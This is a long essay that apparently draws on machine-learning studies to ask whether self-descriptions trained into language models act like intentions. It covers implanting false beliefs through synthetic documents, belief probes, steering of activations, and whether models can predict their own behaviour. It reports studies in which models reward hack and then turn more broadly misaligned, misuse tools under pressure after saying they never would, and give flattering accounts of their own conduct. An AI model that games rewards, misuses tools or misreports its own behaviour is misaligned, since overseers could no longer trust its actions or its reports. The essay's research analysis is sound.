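Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and this made no clear difference to how firmly the models held the false statement. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, and a person who trusted a stranger as much as a university would not be responding to it well.

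A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single text did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but it used the false statement much less in tasks that called for it indirectly. Similarly, the smallest models that learned about Pangolin could describe the chatbots but rarely behaved like them. A model's ability to state a description is therefore poor evidence that it believes the description in any fuller sense.

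Slocum and colleagues studied beliefs about cakes, gravity and public events, none of which depend on what the model thinks. Their results make it likely that training on varied documents can also give a model something like a belief about itself. But the most obvious test, checking whether the model acts accordingly, doesn't distinguish such a belief from a habit.

### One number behind sixteen answers

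Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers to differently worded questions are consistent with one another in the way a believer's would be. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's details, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. In the third, the model predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

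For every case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. Some asked how probable something was. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. If the model has a degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, that this patient has the disease, then *z* alone should be enough to predict all 16 answers fairly well. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

log[P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = α + β × log[*z* / (1 − *z*)]

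α determines how high *z* must be before the model tends to answer yes, and β determines how sharply its answers change around that point. They estimated both numbers separately for each prompt but required β to be positive, so a stronger belief could only make "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, and predicting the answers from that number would show nothing about belief.

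They then estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of differing answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. For the best models, a stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

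Smolin and Wilder also compared prompts that should lead to the same decision. Suppose a bet wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about her average winnings should take the bet if she thinks the event is more than one-third likely. A model should use the same threshold when it is instructed to say yes above one-third, or when it is told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. The strongest model showed little of this difference.

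This is good evidence that capable models meet the consistency condition, at least for one-off decisions, but weaker evidence that they have beliefs. A hospital's risk calculator might also derive all its recommendations from one score, and hardly anyone would say it believes its patients are ill. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They claim only that attributing beliefs helps predict what the models do.

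Their cases also leave out the self-fulfilling aspect of intention. Tamsin's expectation about going to bed helps determine whether she goes, but what the model says about a patient has no effect on whether the patient has kidney disease. A model could pass every one of these tests without having any views about its own conduct.

### Looking inside the network

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in the activations of Llama-3 70B and Google's Gemma-3 27B. They gave the models questions along with misleading claims, for example that according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York. Each model reasoned about the question before giving a final answer.

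To find out which answer the activations favoured along the way, the researchers copied them into separate runs of the same model, where they replaced the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about Paris, they counted that activation as carrying the belief in Paris. The dominance of a belief *b* during a stretch of reasoning *g* is then the share of activations that carry it:

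BD(*g*, *b*) = (1 / (|*g*| × *L*)) × Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(*h*ᵢₗ, *b*)

where |*g*| is the number of steps in the reasoning, *L* is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the activation *h* at step *i* and layer *l* carries the belief and 0 if it doesn't.

The researchers could predict the model's final answer from which of the competing beliefs was dominant. When they altered the activations to strengthen one belief, they steered the model to the matching answer with a success rate of 66.7 to 85.4 per cent. So these states help to produce what the model writes.

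It is less clear that they are beliefs. Someone who thinks "It surely can't be New York" has New York in mind without believing that it is the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over the whole reasoning to reduce the effect of such passing thoughts, but they are still measuring how prominent an answer is. They also define beliefs as representations that arise in response to a particular input. On that definition, Orla has no belief about Celsius until somebody writes to it, whereas Petra believes that she will be in Paris in February even when she is asleep.

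Friedman and Duede object more generally to identifying a model's beliefs mainly by looking inside it. They concentrate on probes, which are small separate classifiers that sort statements into true and false using only the activations the statements produce in the model. One early probe worked on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones, so it can't have been detecting truth in general. Even a probe without this fault might be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts.

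Friedman and Duede's main worry is that a probe may not be able to tell belief from acceptance, Bratman's term for treating something as settled for practical purposes, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and decide what to say in court on that basis, while privately thinking he did it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what people accept varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore think researchers must vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what a model does to find out which it has. In Orla's case, researchers might ask whether the 39 it has just entered on a patient's chart is in Celsius, in a situation where a mistake would be dangerous.

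If Orla merely accepts that it uses Celsius, its state is closer to a settled plan in Bratman's sense than to a belief, so the planning theory would fit it better than cognitivism.

Friedman and Duede support their argument with a case from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields, and biologists first studied how they respond to electrical signals that cover the whole fish. The biologists realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals are mainly for communication, while prey produces much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed. Researchers who don't know what a model does with its self-description in varied circumstances could similarly misinterpret what they find inside it.

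But Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that behaviour isn't enough either. They wanted a single model that would believe any false statement they put in a marked section of its prompt, without role-playing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on documents about thousands of invented facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated the fact. They then put new facts in the prompt and asked simple questions. The original model used the new fact without mentioning the prompt 9 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so 86 per cent of the time. But the trained model gave in to pushback more readily than models that had each learned one fact from documents.

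Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. This made it look more like a believer, but it made the test less trustworthy, because a model can learn not to mention the prompt without coming to believe anything. So they checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its activations as it answered. These words appeared in the original model but were nearly absent in the fine-tuned model, with or without the reward. Here the activations helped to interpret the behaviour, although Friedman and Duede are right that activations are hard to interpret without knowing how a model behaves.

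### Whose belief would it be?

Suppose a model meets these conditions, and something in it counts as the belief that Orla uses Celsius. An intention must be about one's own conduct, so this belief can be an intention only if the network that has it is Orla, which is not obvious.

According to the role-play reading, a learned self-description is not a belief. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. An actor who announces on stage that he will kill the king does not intend to kill anyone. Jacob Andreas had already suggested, in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), that networks trained to continue text can learn to represent the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written it, since these affect what comes next. Anthropic's persona selection model, published in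 2026, applies this idea to assistants. On this account, a network first learns to write as many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

If this is right, a model can act as a description says without believing that "I" will do something. The network has learned that Orla uses Celsius, so when the prompt calls for Orla's next reply, the most likely one is in Celsius, and the network writes that. Similarly, a speechwriter who knows that a senator always opens with a joke will start the speech with one. Her belief is about the senator, and it would be just as useful for predicting the speech as for writing it.

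A cognitivist could reply that the speechwriter does intend to write a joke, and that this intention is a belief about what she herself will do. That seems fair, but her belief about the senator is still only a premise in the reasoning that leads to this intention. Similarly, if the network has anything like an intention, it would be a separate state about what it is about to write. The description it learned in training would at most be one of the grounds for that state.

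The cognitivist might instead say that the belief and the intention both belong to Orla. Unlike Hamlet, who can't do anything outside the play, Orla answers real people and might send emails or run programs. In his later work, Velleman compares ordinary agents to improvising actors who play themselves. If people act by enacting an idea of who they are, then enacting a character doesn't rule out having intentions.

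The comparison is limited because the human improviser is the person he plays, whereas a developer can give a network another part by changing a name in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one scenario when the prompt called it by a random name. The reply also requires that Orla's view of itself affect what Orla does. If the network writes "I use Celsius" when asked, and gives temperatures in Celsius, because it expects Orla to do both, then Orla's supposed belief about itself explains neither the statement nor the choice of unit.

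Smolin and Wilder show one way to begin separating the candidates. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. So even a model's view of a kidney patient belongs partly to the network, which is the same in every conversation, and partly to the particular conversation. A self-description learned in training belongs to the network, along with everything else it learned about Orla. That makes it more like a standing trait than a decision someone has just made.

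### Expecting to trip

Even if the belief belongs to the right agent, it could still be a mere prediction. Bratman's objection to Velleman, the promiscuity problem, shows how hard it is to distinguish an intention from a prediction. In Velleman's early theory, people want to know what they are doing, and this desire moves them to do what they expect to do. But people also expect to do things they don't intend. A walker on an icy path may have excellent evidence that she will trip. If expecting to do something gives her a motive to do it, she should feel drawn to tripping, much as Tamsin feels drawn to bed once she expects to go. Instead, the walker takes shorter steps and holds on to the rail.

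The walker's case suggests that people have no general tendency to fulfil their expectations. The insomniac's expectation that he will lie awake does fulfil itself, but he dreads lying awake and doesn't intend it. So being self-fulfilling isn't enough to make an expectation an intention.

Velleman's definition of intention requires a desire for the expectation to come true, so it excludes the insomniac. The walker has no such desire either, so the definition rightly implies that she doesn't intend to trip. But the objection was that her desire to know what she is doing should push her towards tripping anyway, and a definition of intention can't explain why it doesn't.

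Velleman can say that this desire is only one motive among many. It may decide what Tamsin does when she is torn between bed and her book, but it is weaker than the walker's wish to stay on her feet. That is plausible, though it implies that the walker still has some motive to trip. Expecting to fall should then make a child playing in deep snow more likely to fall, if she doesn't mind falling.

He can also point out that the walker expects to trip by accident, so if she threw herself to the ground, she wouldn't be doing what she expected. This reply works for accidents, but people also have unwelcome expectations about things they would do on purpose. Clark's employee expects to give in to her longing to tell off her boss, though she doesn't intend to.

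Finally, Velleman thinks that people want to understand what they do as well as know it, so they prefer actions that make sense to them. Falling over for no reason would baffle the walker, but the employee's outburst would make sense to her, so on this view her expectation should make it more likely. Perhaps it does, since people who are sure they will give in sometimes give in sooner. If so, her expectation fails to be an intention only because she doesn't endorse it.

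Marušić and Schwenkler avoid the problem by making endorsement part of their view from the start. Neither the walker nor the employee believes that she will do the thing because it is worth doing, so neither belief is an intention.

### Do models conform to descriptions they have reason to reject?

Researchers can choose what a model is trained to expect of itself. If a trained self-description works like an intention, the model should conform more readily to descriptions it has reason to endorse than to ones that are unwelcome or disavowed in the training texts. If it works like a prediction, conformity should depend only on whether the description seems true.

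The experiments on self-descriptions don't settle this. Tice and colleagues found a much larger effect from documents about well-behaved AIs than from documents about badly behaved ones. This doesn't necessarily show a preference for the better description, because the documents about well-behaved AIs also contained reasons for behaving well. The models also learned from the documents during their original training, when they had no settled character that the worse description could conflict with.

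Slocum and colleagues trained language models on documents that each began with a notice saying that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified the false claims. These warnings weakened the models' belief in obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. The models understood the notices, since they recognised that the documents were false when asked whether such documents were trustworthy.

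If the same is true of self-descriptions, training on "It is a myth that Orla uses Celsius" could make Orla use Celsius. A person can be influenced by a rumour she knows to be false, but she wouldn't normally form an intention that way. But the experiment concerned facts about the world, and it tested only how models come to hold a description, which is half of the promiscuity problem. The other half is whether a model, unlike the walker, acts on a description of itself that it rejects.

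In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) come closer to testing the connection between what a model endorses and what it does. They started from the finding that models which learn to reward hack often start to behave badly in other ways, such as deceiving users. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model seemed convinced. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks.

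They then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It ended up behaving worse than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. On a combined measure of misalignment, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across training runs, while the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If its professed belief had been self-fulfilling, it would have learned to cheat but otherwise behaved well.

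Another set of documents did have the intended effect. These described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model didn't make. After learning to cheat, the model gave this kind of moral reasoning much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the one between cheating and bad character. They used only one model and one set of problems, and they suspect that the documents about acceptable cheating strengthened the old association.

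In these experiments, the model's later behavior depended less on what it endorsed than on how well the new description fitted what it had already learned. We would expect this of predictions. A forecaster who has seen a thousand cheats turn out badly won't change her forecast much because of a few articles defending them. But a person who has decided to cheat on one test and otherwise behave well can rely on her decision, even if most cheats turn out badly.

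Two results do show that models can learn something in one situation without carrying it over to others. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the prompt listed the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer treated them as true. It might only have learned to read the facts off the prompt, but Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role and did not change its ordinary beliefs. Jose and Stastny found something similar when they told the model, during the coding problems, that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never cheated.

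In both cases, the prompt gave the model a different explanation of what it was doing. A model that pretends under instruction, or cheats with permission, has learned little about what the assistant is like without such instructions or permission. This fits the role-play reading well. The model seems to reject a description when the training gives it another role to attach the description to, whereas the walker needs no other role to resist tripping.

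## Do models know what they will do, as someone with an intention does?

Once Petra has decided to fly to Paris, she can say where she will be in February without checking how often she has gone on trips she planned. Her friends have to ask her or look at her diary. Anscombe called such practical knowledge "knowledge without observation", and meant to exclude inference as well. Petra still has to read the departure board to find her plane, but on this view she knows more about where she is going than she could learn by watching herself.

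If a trained self-description works as an intention, it should give a model something like the knowledge that people with intentions have of what they will do. The model should be able to say what it will do more accurately than an outsider with the same evidence. Researchers have tested whether models can do this, though it isn't obvious how even people do it.

### Is deciding just wishful thinking?

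According to cognitivists, as soon as Petra decides to go to Paris, she believes that she will go. But she may have had no good evidence for this before she decided. Grice objected that this makes decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Wanting her train to be on time doesn't entitle a traveller to conclude that it will be, and Grice thought the same rule applied to beliefs about one's own future. So he thought Petra has to infer that she will go from the state of her will and what she knows of her abilities.

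Harman and Velleman reply that the evidence for a belief doesn't have to come before the belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their view, people may form a belief if they know it will be true and that they will have enough evidence for it once they have formed it. Petra knows her intentions are generally effective, so once she intends to go, her intention will be good evidence that she is going. The traveller can't reason this way, because believing that her train will be on time has no effect on the train.

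This answers the objection that Petra's belief lacks evidence, but it doesn't explain why she should form that belief rather than the belief that she is staying at home. Either belief would be equally well supported once she had formed it. Velleman willingly accepts this, since it is the epistemic freedom he attributes to people like Tamsin.

Langton objects that the reply treats intention as a kind of faith. Harman and Velleman's conditions seem to allow someone with no evidence that she can leap a great chasm to believe that she can, as long as she knows that believing it would make her succeed. As with the coloured card, it is doubtful that she could or should form the belief on those grounds. Ordinary decisions don't seem to work this way, since Petra doesn't become able to board a plane by believing that she will board one.

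Setiya's answer relies on abilities of this kind, since he thinks know-how may exempt an intention from the usual need for prior evidence. Petra knows how to get to Paris, but the leaper doesn't know how to cross the chasm. Know-how also explains why Petra gets credit when her belief comes true, since she made it true by using an ability she already had. This handles the chasm case well, but a follower of Grice could point out that Petra knows how to get to New York too. Her know-how can't entitle her to believe that she will be in Paris rather than New York. Setiya presumably has to say that her reasons for going settle that, as Marušić and Schwenkler do.

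Other philosophers, including Velleman in later work, say that such a belief can count as knowledge if intentions like Petra's reliably lead to the act. That standard is the easiest to apply to a model, because it only requires comparing what the model says it will do with what it does.

Anscombe adds that if Petra says she is going to Paris and then doesn't go, and she wasn't mistaken about the means, the mistake is in her performance and not in her judgement. A forecaster who said she would go has misjudged her.

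### Asking models how they would behave

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared what models say they would do with what they do, using nine evaluations of behaviours such as discrimination, lying under pressure, misusing tools and blackmail. They tested six small or medium-sized models once each, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without step-by-step reasoning. This gave twelve entries from six companies.

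Each evaluation covers a range of conditions. In the evaluation of giving in to pressure, for example, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user insists that another answer is right, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its answer. In a separate conversation, they describe the situation and ask the model how many times out of 100 it would abandon its answer. They then calculate the correlation *r* between the predicted and measured rates across conditions. The correlation is 1 if the two rates rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that makes the same prediction for every condition also scores 0.

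| What the predictor had to go on | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about capable AI agents in general |
| The model's measured conduct in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 for another model given the same record |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about capable AI agents in general |
| The measured conduct of other models | not applicable | +0.53 for their average, without consulting the model at all |

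When the models had only a description, their statements about themselves had almost no relation to their conduct. More information made those statements more accurate, but it helped other predictors at least as much. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 for the exact items is small enough to be due to chance, so asking about AI agents in general may not be better than asking the model about itself. But if the model had practical knowledge, asking about AI agents in general should have been clearly worse.

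Blandfort and Pawar also compared how well each model's answers matched its own conduct and that of other models. With the exact items, the correlation was +0.27 for the model's own conduct and +0.25 for other models' conduct. When they asked six of the models to predict how accurate each of the six would be in different exam subjects, the other five all predicted Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy better than it did.

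These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing distinctive for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know as

1 − (*r*ₚₒₒₗ / *c*)²

where *r*ₚₒₒₗ is the correlation between the model's conduct and the average conduct of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The result is only about 0.04 for accuracy in exam subjects, because models find the same subjects hard. It reaches about 0.97 for an evaluation in which the model works as an airline's agent and a customer presses it to break the rules. The models did no better there, with correlations of +0.01 from a description and +0.11 from the test items. But the items show only how the conversation opens, and a person might also struggle to say how she would respond to an hour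 of argument she hadn't heard yet.

Larger models weren't clearly better at predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the larger models' correlations were higher by 0.02, with a margin of error that doesn't rule out a modest improvement. When larger models did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better.

Asking a model about itself did consistently make the answer more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is bad, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the items. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably from text about them, and apply it to themselves with a favourable bias. This fits the role-play reading, on which the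 model describes a character it has read about.

### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach four models to predict their own answers. They used yes-or-no questions in 151 categories and recorded how each model answered them. During fine-tuning, they showed the model a few questions from one category, asked how often it would say yes to 100 questions like these, and gave the measured figure as the right answer. They held out 40 categories for testing.

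The test measured how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when the question is worded so that "yes" endorses it than when "no" does. Models agree with things at similar rates but differ a lot in this gap, so a model can't predict its own gap well by describing a typical assistant.

| Model | Before training: predictions and conduct | After training: predictions and new conduct | After training: predictions and old conduct | Size of the change in conduct |
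|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict themselves better, but the training also changed how they behaved. This change was not self-fulfilment, because a description fulfils itself only if behaviour moves towards it. The training records described what the models were already doing, so a model that matched its record would not have changed.

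In the test categories, the models had no record to match, only the predictions they made after training. Blandfort and Pawar report how far the conduct moved, but not whether it moved towards those predictions. Their correlations suggest different answers for Qwen and Llama. Qwen's predictions fit its old conduct better than its new conduct, so its conduct seems to have moved away from them. Llama's predictions fit its new conduct better, although Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be.

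Llama is therefore the only possible case of self-fulfilment among the four, and the case is weak. Its conduct may have moved towards its predictions, but its predictions may instead have followed its conduct, or the training may have shifted both. The correlations also don't measure the overall level. If training had raised every gap by the same amount, they would not have changed, even if the predictions were now much too low. A better test would be to train the model on false records, with some rates too high and others too low. If its conduct moved towards the false rates, the descriptions would be self-fulfilling.

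The discrimination evaluation gives some evidence about direction. After training, three of the four models became easier to predict from the average conduct of other models, so they had become more typical. DeepSeek became less typical. Neither change shows that a model came to match its own record.

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and it resembles Tamsin's problem of finding a prediction that stays accurate once she has made it. A record is a fixed point if a model trained on it still behaves as the record describes. Gemma nearly reached one in a single round, because its conduct hardly changed. But Tamsin's conduct changes because of what she expects, whereas training can change a model's conduct for reasons unrelated to the record's content.

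### Predicting a single answer

An earlier experiment seemed to show that models have special knowledge of themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would answer particular prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

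Untrained models did badly at predicting themselves, so Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. A different model trained on the same examples predicted the first model's behaviour less well. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4 against 36.6 per cent), so the advantage wasn't just due to one model being better at the task. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

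Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would write and then reporting the property it was asked about. This would have something in common with practical knowledge, because the model would find out what it would answer by considering the question, much as Daniel finds out whether he will go to the wedding by considering whether to go. It would also explain why the models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a model presumably can't compose a whole story internally before answering.

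But a model doesn't seem to need any idea of itself to simulate itself. Blandfort and Pawar showed models exam questions and asked how well another named model would do. Their predictions fitted their own performance (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). A person wondering whether her sister could solve a crossword clue may likewise try to solve it herself.

Self-simulation also doesn't tell a model how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on Llama 3.3 70B and raised its accuracy on single prompts from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. Its statements about its behaviour across situations hardly improved, and the average correlation rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that what a model is about to write is already present in its activations, so training only has to connect the question to it. How often the model would give in over many conversations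 isn't present in any one of them. They call this speculative, but it would explain why training improved the first ability much more than the second.

After teaching GPT-4o to predict itself, Binder and colleagues also changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its behaviour would change. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. The change in behaviour came first and the predictions followed, whereas a self-fulfilling belief brings about the behaviour it predicts.

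Researchers still disagree about whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves:

- Song and colleagues, whose work *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, argue that models are simply better at predicting models similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) similarly warns that differences between two models could produce the advantage without any introspection.
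- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Binder and colleagues had found much the same when they asked whether a model would change its answer if challenged.
- *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to how they behave, on a set of tests designed to separate it from outside inference. But doing well on one of its tasks didn't reliably carry over to others.
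- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even in a family of models that doesn't reason in steps before answering.

The finding about explanations is the most promising for a cognitivist. Anscombe thought that people who act for a reason can answer the question "Why?", and that their answers show they know what they are doing. A model meets at least part of this requirement if its explanations contain information that other models lack. But the models gave these explanations after they had answered, so the explanations may show only that a model can account for what it has already done.

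### Models that report what they were trained to do

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without ever describing it to them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that the models could then describe the behaviour, though they hadn't been trained to do so. For example, a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

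Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such reports still match a model's behaviour after it changes again. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, sometimes become harmful in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues induced this in GPT-4.1 and then reversed it by further fine-tuning. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful when misaligned than they did before the misalignment or after its reversal. None of them had examples of their behaviour in the prompt.

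This is compatible with the finding that models have little self-knowledge and tend to rate themselves too favourably, because the studies asked about different things. Vaugrante and colleagues asked about one broad trait that training had just changed a great deal, and compared each model with earlier and later versions of itself. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to say in which of many situations they were more likely to misbehave. A model could do well on the first task and badly on the second, just as someone can know that she has become bad-tempered without being able to say which colleagues she snaps at most.

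A model that has become harmful may say alarming things about everything, including itself. In that case, its rating of its own harmfulness would be accurate only by coincidence. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the model also rates other AI systems as more harmful.

Even if the reports are real self-knowledge, the models described their conduct only after being trained in it. Nobody tested whether telling them that they wrote insecure code would lead them to write it. The models could still have an intention. If a programmer decided to sabotage her employer, her decision would produce both the bad code and her knowledge that it was bad, and if she changed her mind, both would change. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that models can sometimes report their trained behaviour even when fine-tuning only added a fixed vector to their activations. As with the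 model that made cautious choices and called itself cautious, one simple shift may produce the conduct and the report separately. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the report without training the conduct and see whether the conduct changed too.

### Is the question the wrong one?

A cognitivist could object that most of these experiments have the model forecast its own behavior. If a friend asked Petra in how many out of 100 exams she would cheat, she could properly answer "none", because she has decided not to cheat. If she said "about twelve", we would think she hadn't decided. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that evidence can't settle a question that is up to her. Asking a model for a rate invites it to predict its conduct as an observer would, so it isn't surprising if it does no better than other observers.

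Some of Blandfort and Pawar's own results support this objection. When they asked about the model itself and gave only a description of the situation, 72 per cent of the answers were exactly zero. When they asked the same question about an AI assistant in general, 49 per cent were. In their written answers, the models tended to state a policy when asked about themselves, such as "I would not". When asked about assistants in general, they estimated from how such systems usually respond to pressure. The models may therefore have been stating resolutions about themselves rather than making flattering forecasts.

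This can't be the whole explanation, because models also rated themselves slightly higher than AI agents in general on exam accuracy, which they can't improve just by deciding to. That suggests part of the difference is ordinary bias.

If the zeros are resolutions, the models often fail to keep them. In the evaluation that puts models under increasing pressure to misuse tools, every model said it would never do so. The models whose conduct varied enough to be scored misused them in about 42 per cent of cases on average. Following Anscombe, the cognitivist could call these mistakes of performance. But if a person broke a resolution that often when nothing prevented her from keeping it, we would wonder whether she had ever made it. Even if she had, she wouldn't have known what she was going to do, whether such knowledge requires reliable intentions, as Velleman came to think, or good evidence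 that they will be effective.

Blandfort and Pawar also ran a check that applies even if the models were stating policies. For each condition, they subtracted the model's answer about assistants in general from its answer about itself. They then asked whether this difference matched the way the model's conduct differed from that of other models:

correlation of (answer about itself − answer about assistants) with (its own rate − average rate of other models)

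If a model's policies guided its conduct, the correlation should be positive, because a model that was more firmly against something than it thought other assistants were should do it less than they do. In four versions of the test, the correlation was between −0.03 and +0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. So what the models added when they spoke about themselves did not predict how they would differ from other models.

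The cognitivist's best remaining reply is that none of these models had the chance to act on a decision. The researchers asked a model about a kind of situation in one conversation and tested it in another, and nothing it said in the first carried over to the second. Only something already in the weights could affect both. Petra's decision, by contrast, stays with her until she boards the plane. These results therefore count against the idea that models have standing intentions about how to behave and know them as people know their own. They don't show what happens when a model decides to do something and can still refer to that decision when the time comes to act.

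## Do models form and keep intentions for particular acts?

Cognitivists mostly discuss intentions to do something in particular, such as flying to Paris in February, but most of the self-descriptions that researchers have trained into models are general. Suppose Orla's training articles reported that it is honest, and a user asks it whether her poor business plan is any good. "Orla is honest" describes how Orla behaves in general, whereas an intention to tell this user that her plan won't work concerns a single reply.

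People have many standing traits that they don't intend to have. A shy man expects to say little at parties, usually correctly, but he hasn't settled on saying little. A doctor who says "I don't lie to patients", however, may be stating a policy she has settled on. The difference shows when they turn out to be wrong. If the shy man talks all evening, he was less shy than he thought, whereas if the doctor lies to a patient, she has broken her own rule, and the mistake is in her performance, as Anscombe would say.

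A policy like the doctor's can reasonably count as an intention. It concerns her own conduct, she has settled on it, and it rules out some options before she considers them. A strong cognitivist could say that the policy is her belief that she will tell patients the truth if they ask, which she holds because doing so is worthwhile. This has the same form as Petra's belief that she will fly to Paris if the airline isn't on strike. But to act on the policy on a particular morning, the doctor still has to notice that a patient is asking for the truth, work out what to say, and say it.

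For "Orla is honest" to work as an intention, the model has to apply the description to the user's question, arrive at something more specific, and reply as it does because of that. If training only made honest replies more likely in general, the model would have a trait, like the shy man, rather than an intention.

### From the word "honest" to an honest reply

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's conduct also improved when nobody interrupted it, though the researchers hadn't trained it to act on those principles in those situations.

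To find out why, they used a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model is disposed to say at a given moment, whether or not it is about to say them. For each layer ℓ of the network, they calculated how small changes in the activations *h* affect the final layer, which determines the next token:

J_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t]

Here *t* is the position in the text where the change occurs, *t*′ is the same position or a later one, and E is an average over positions and a thousand prompts. The list of words comes from multiplying the activations by J_ℓ and converting the result into tokens as the network normally does at its final layer.

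After the training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared on the list while the model was acting without interruption. When the researchers removed the corresponding parts of the activations, most of the improvement disappeared. So something connected with honesty was active as the model acted and helped cause the better behavior. The experiments with documents about AI systems didn't show this, because a document could change a model's behavior without the model drawing on anything like the description when it acts.

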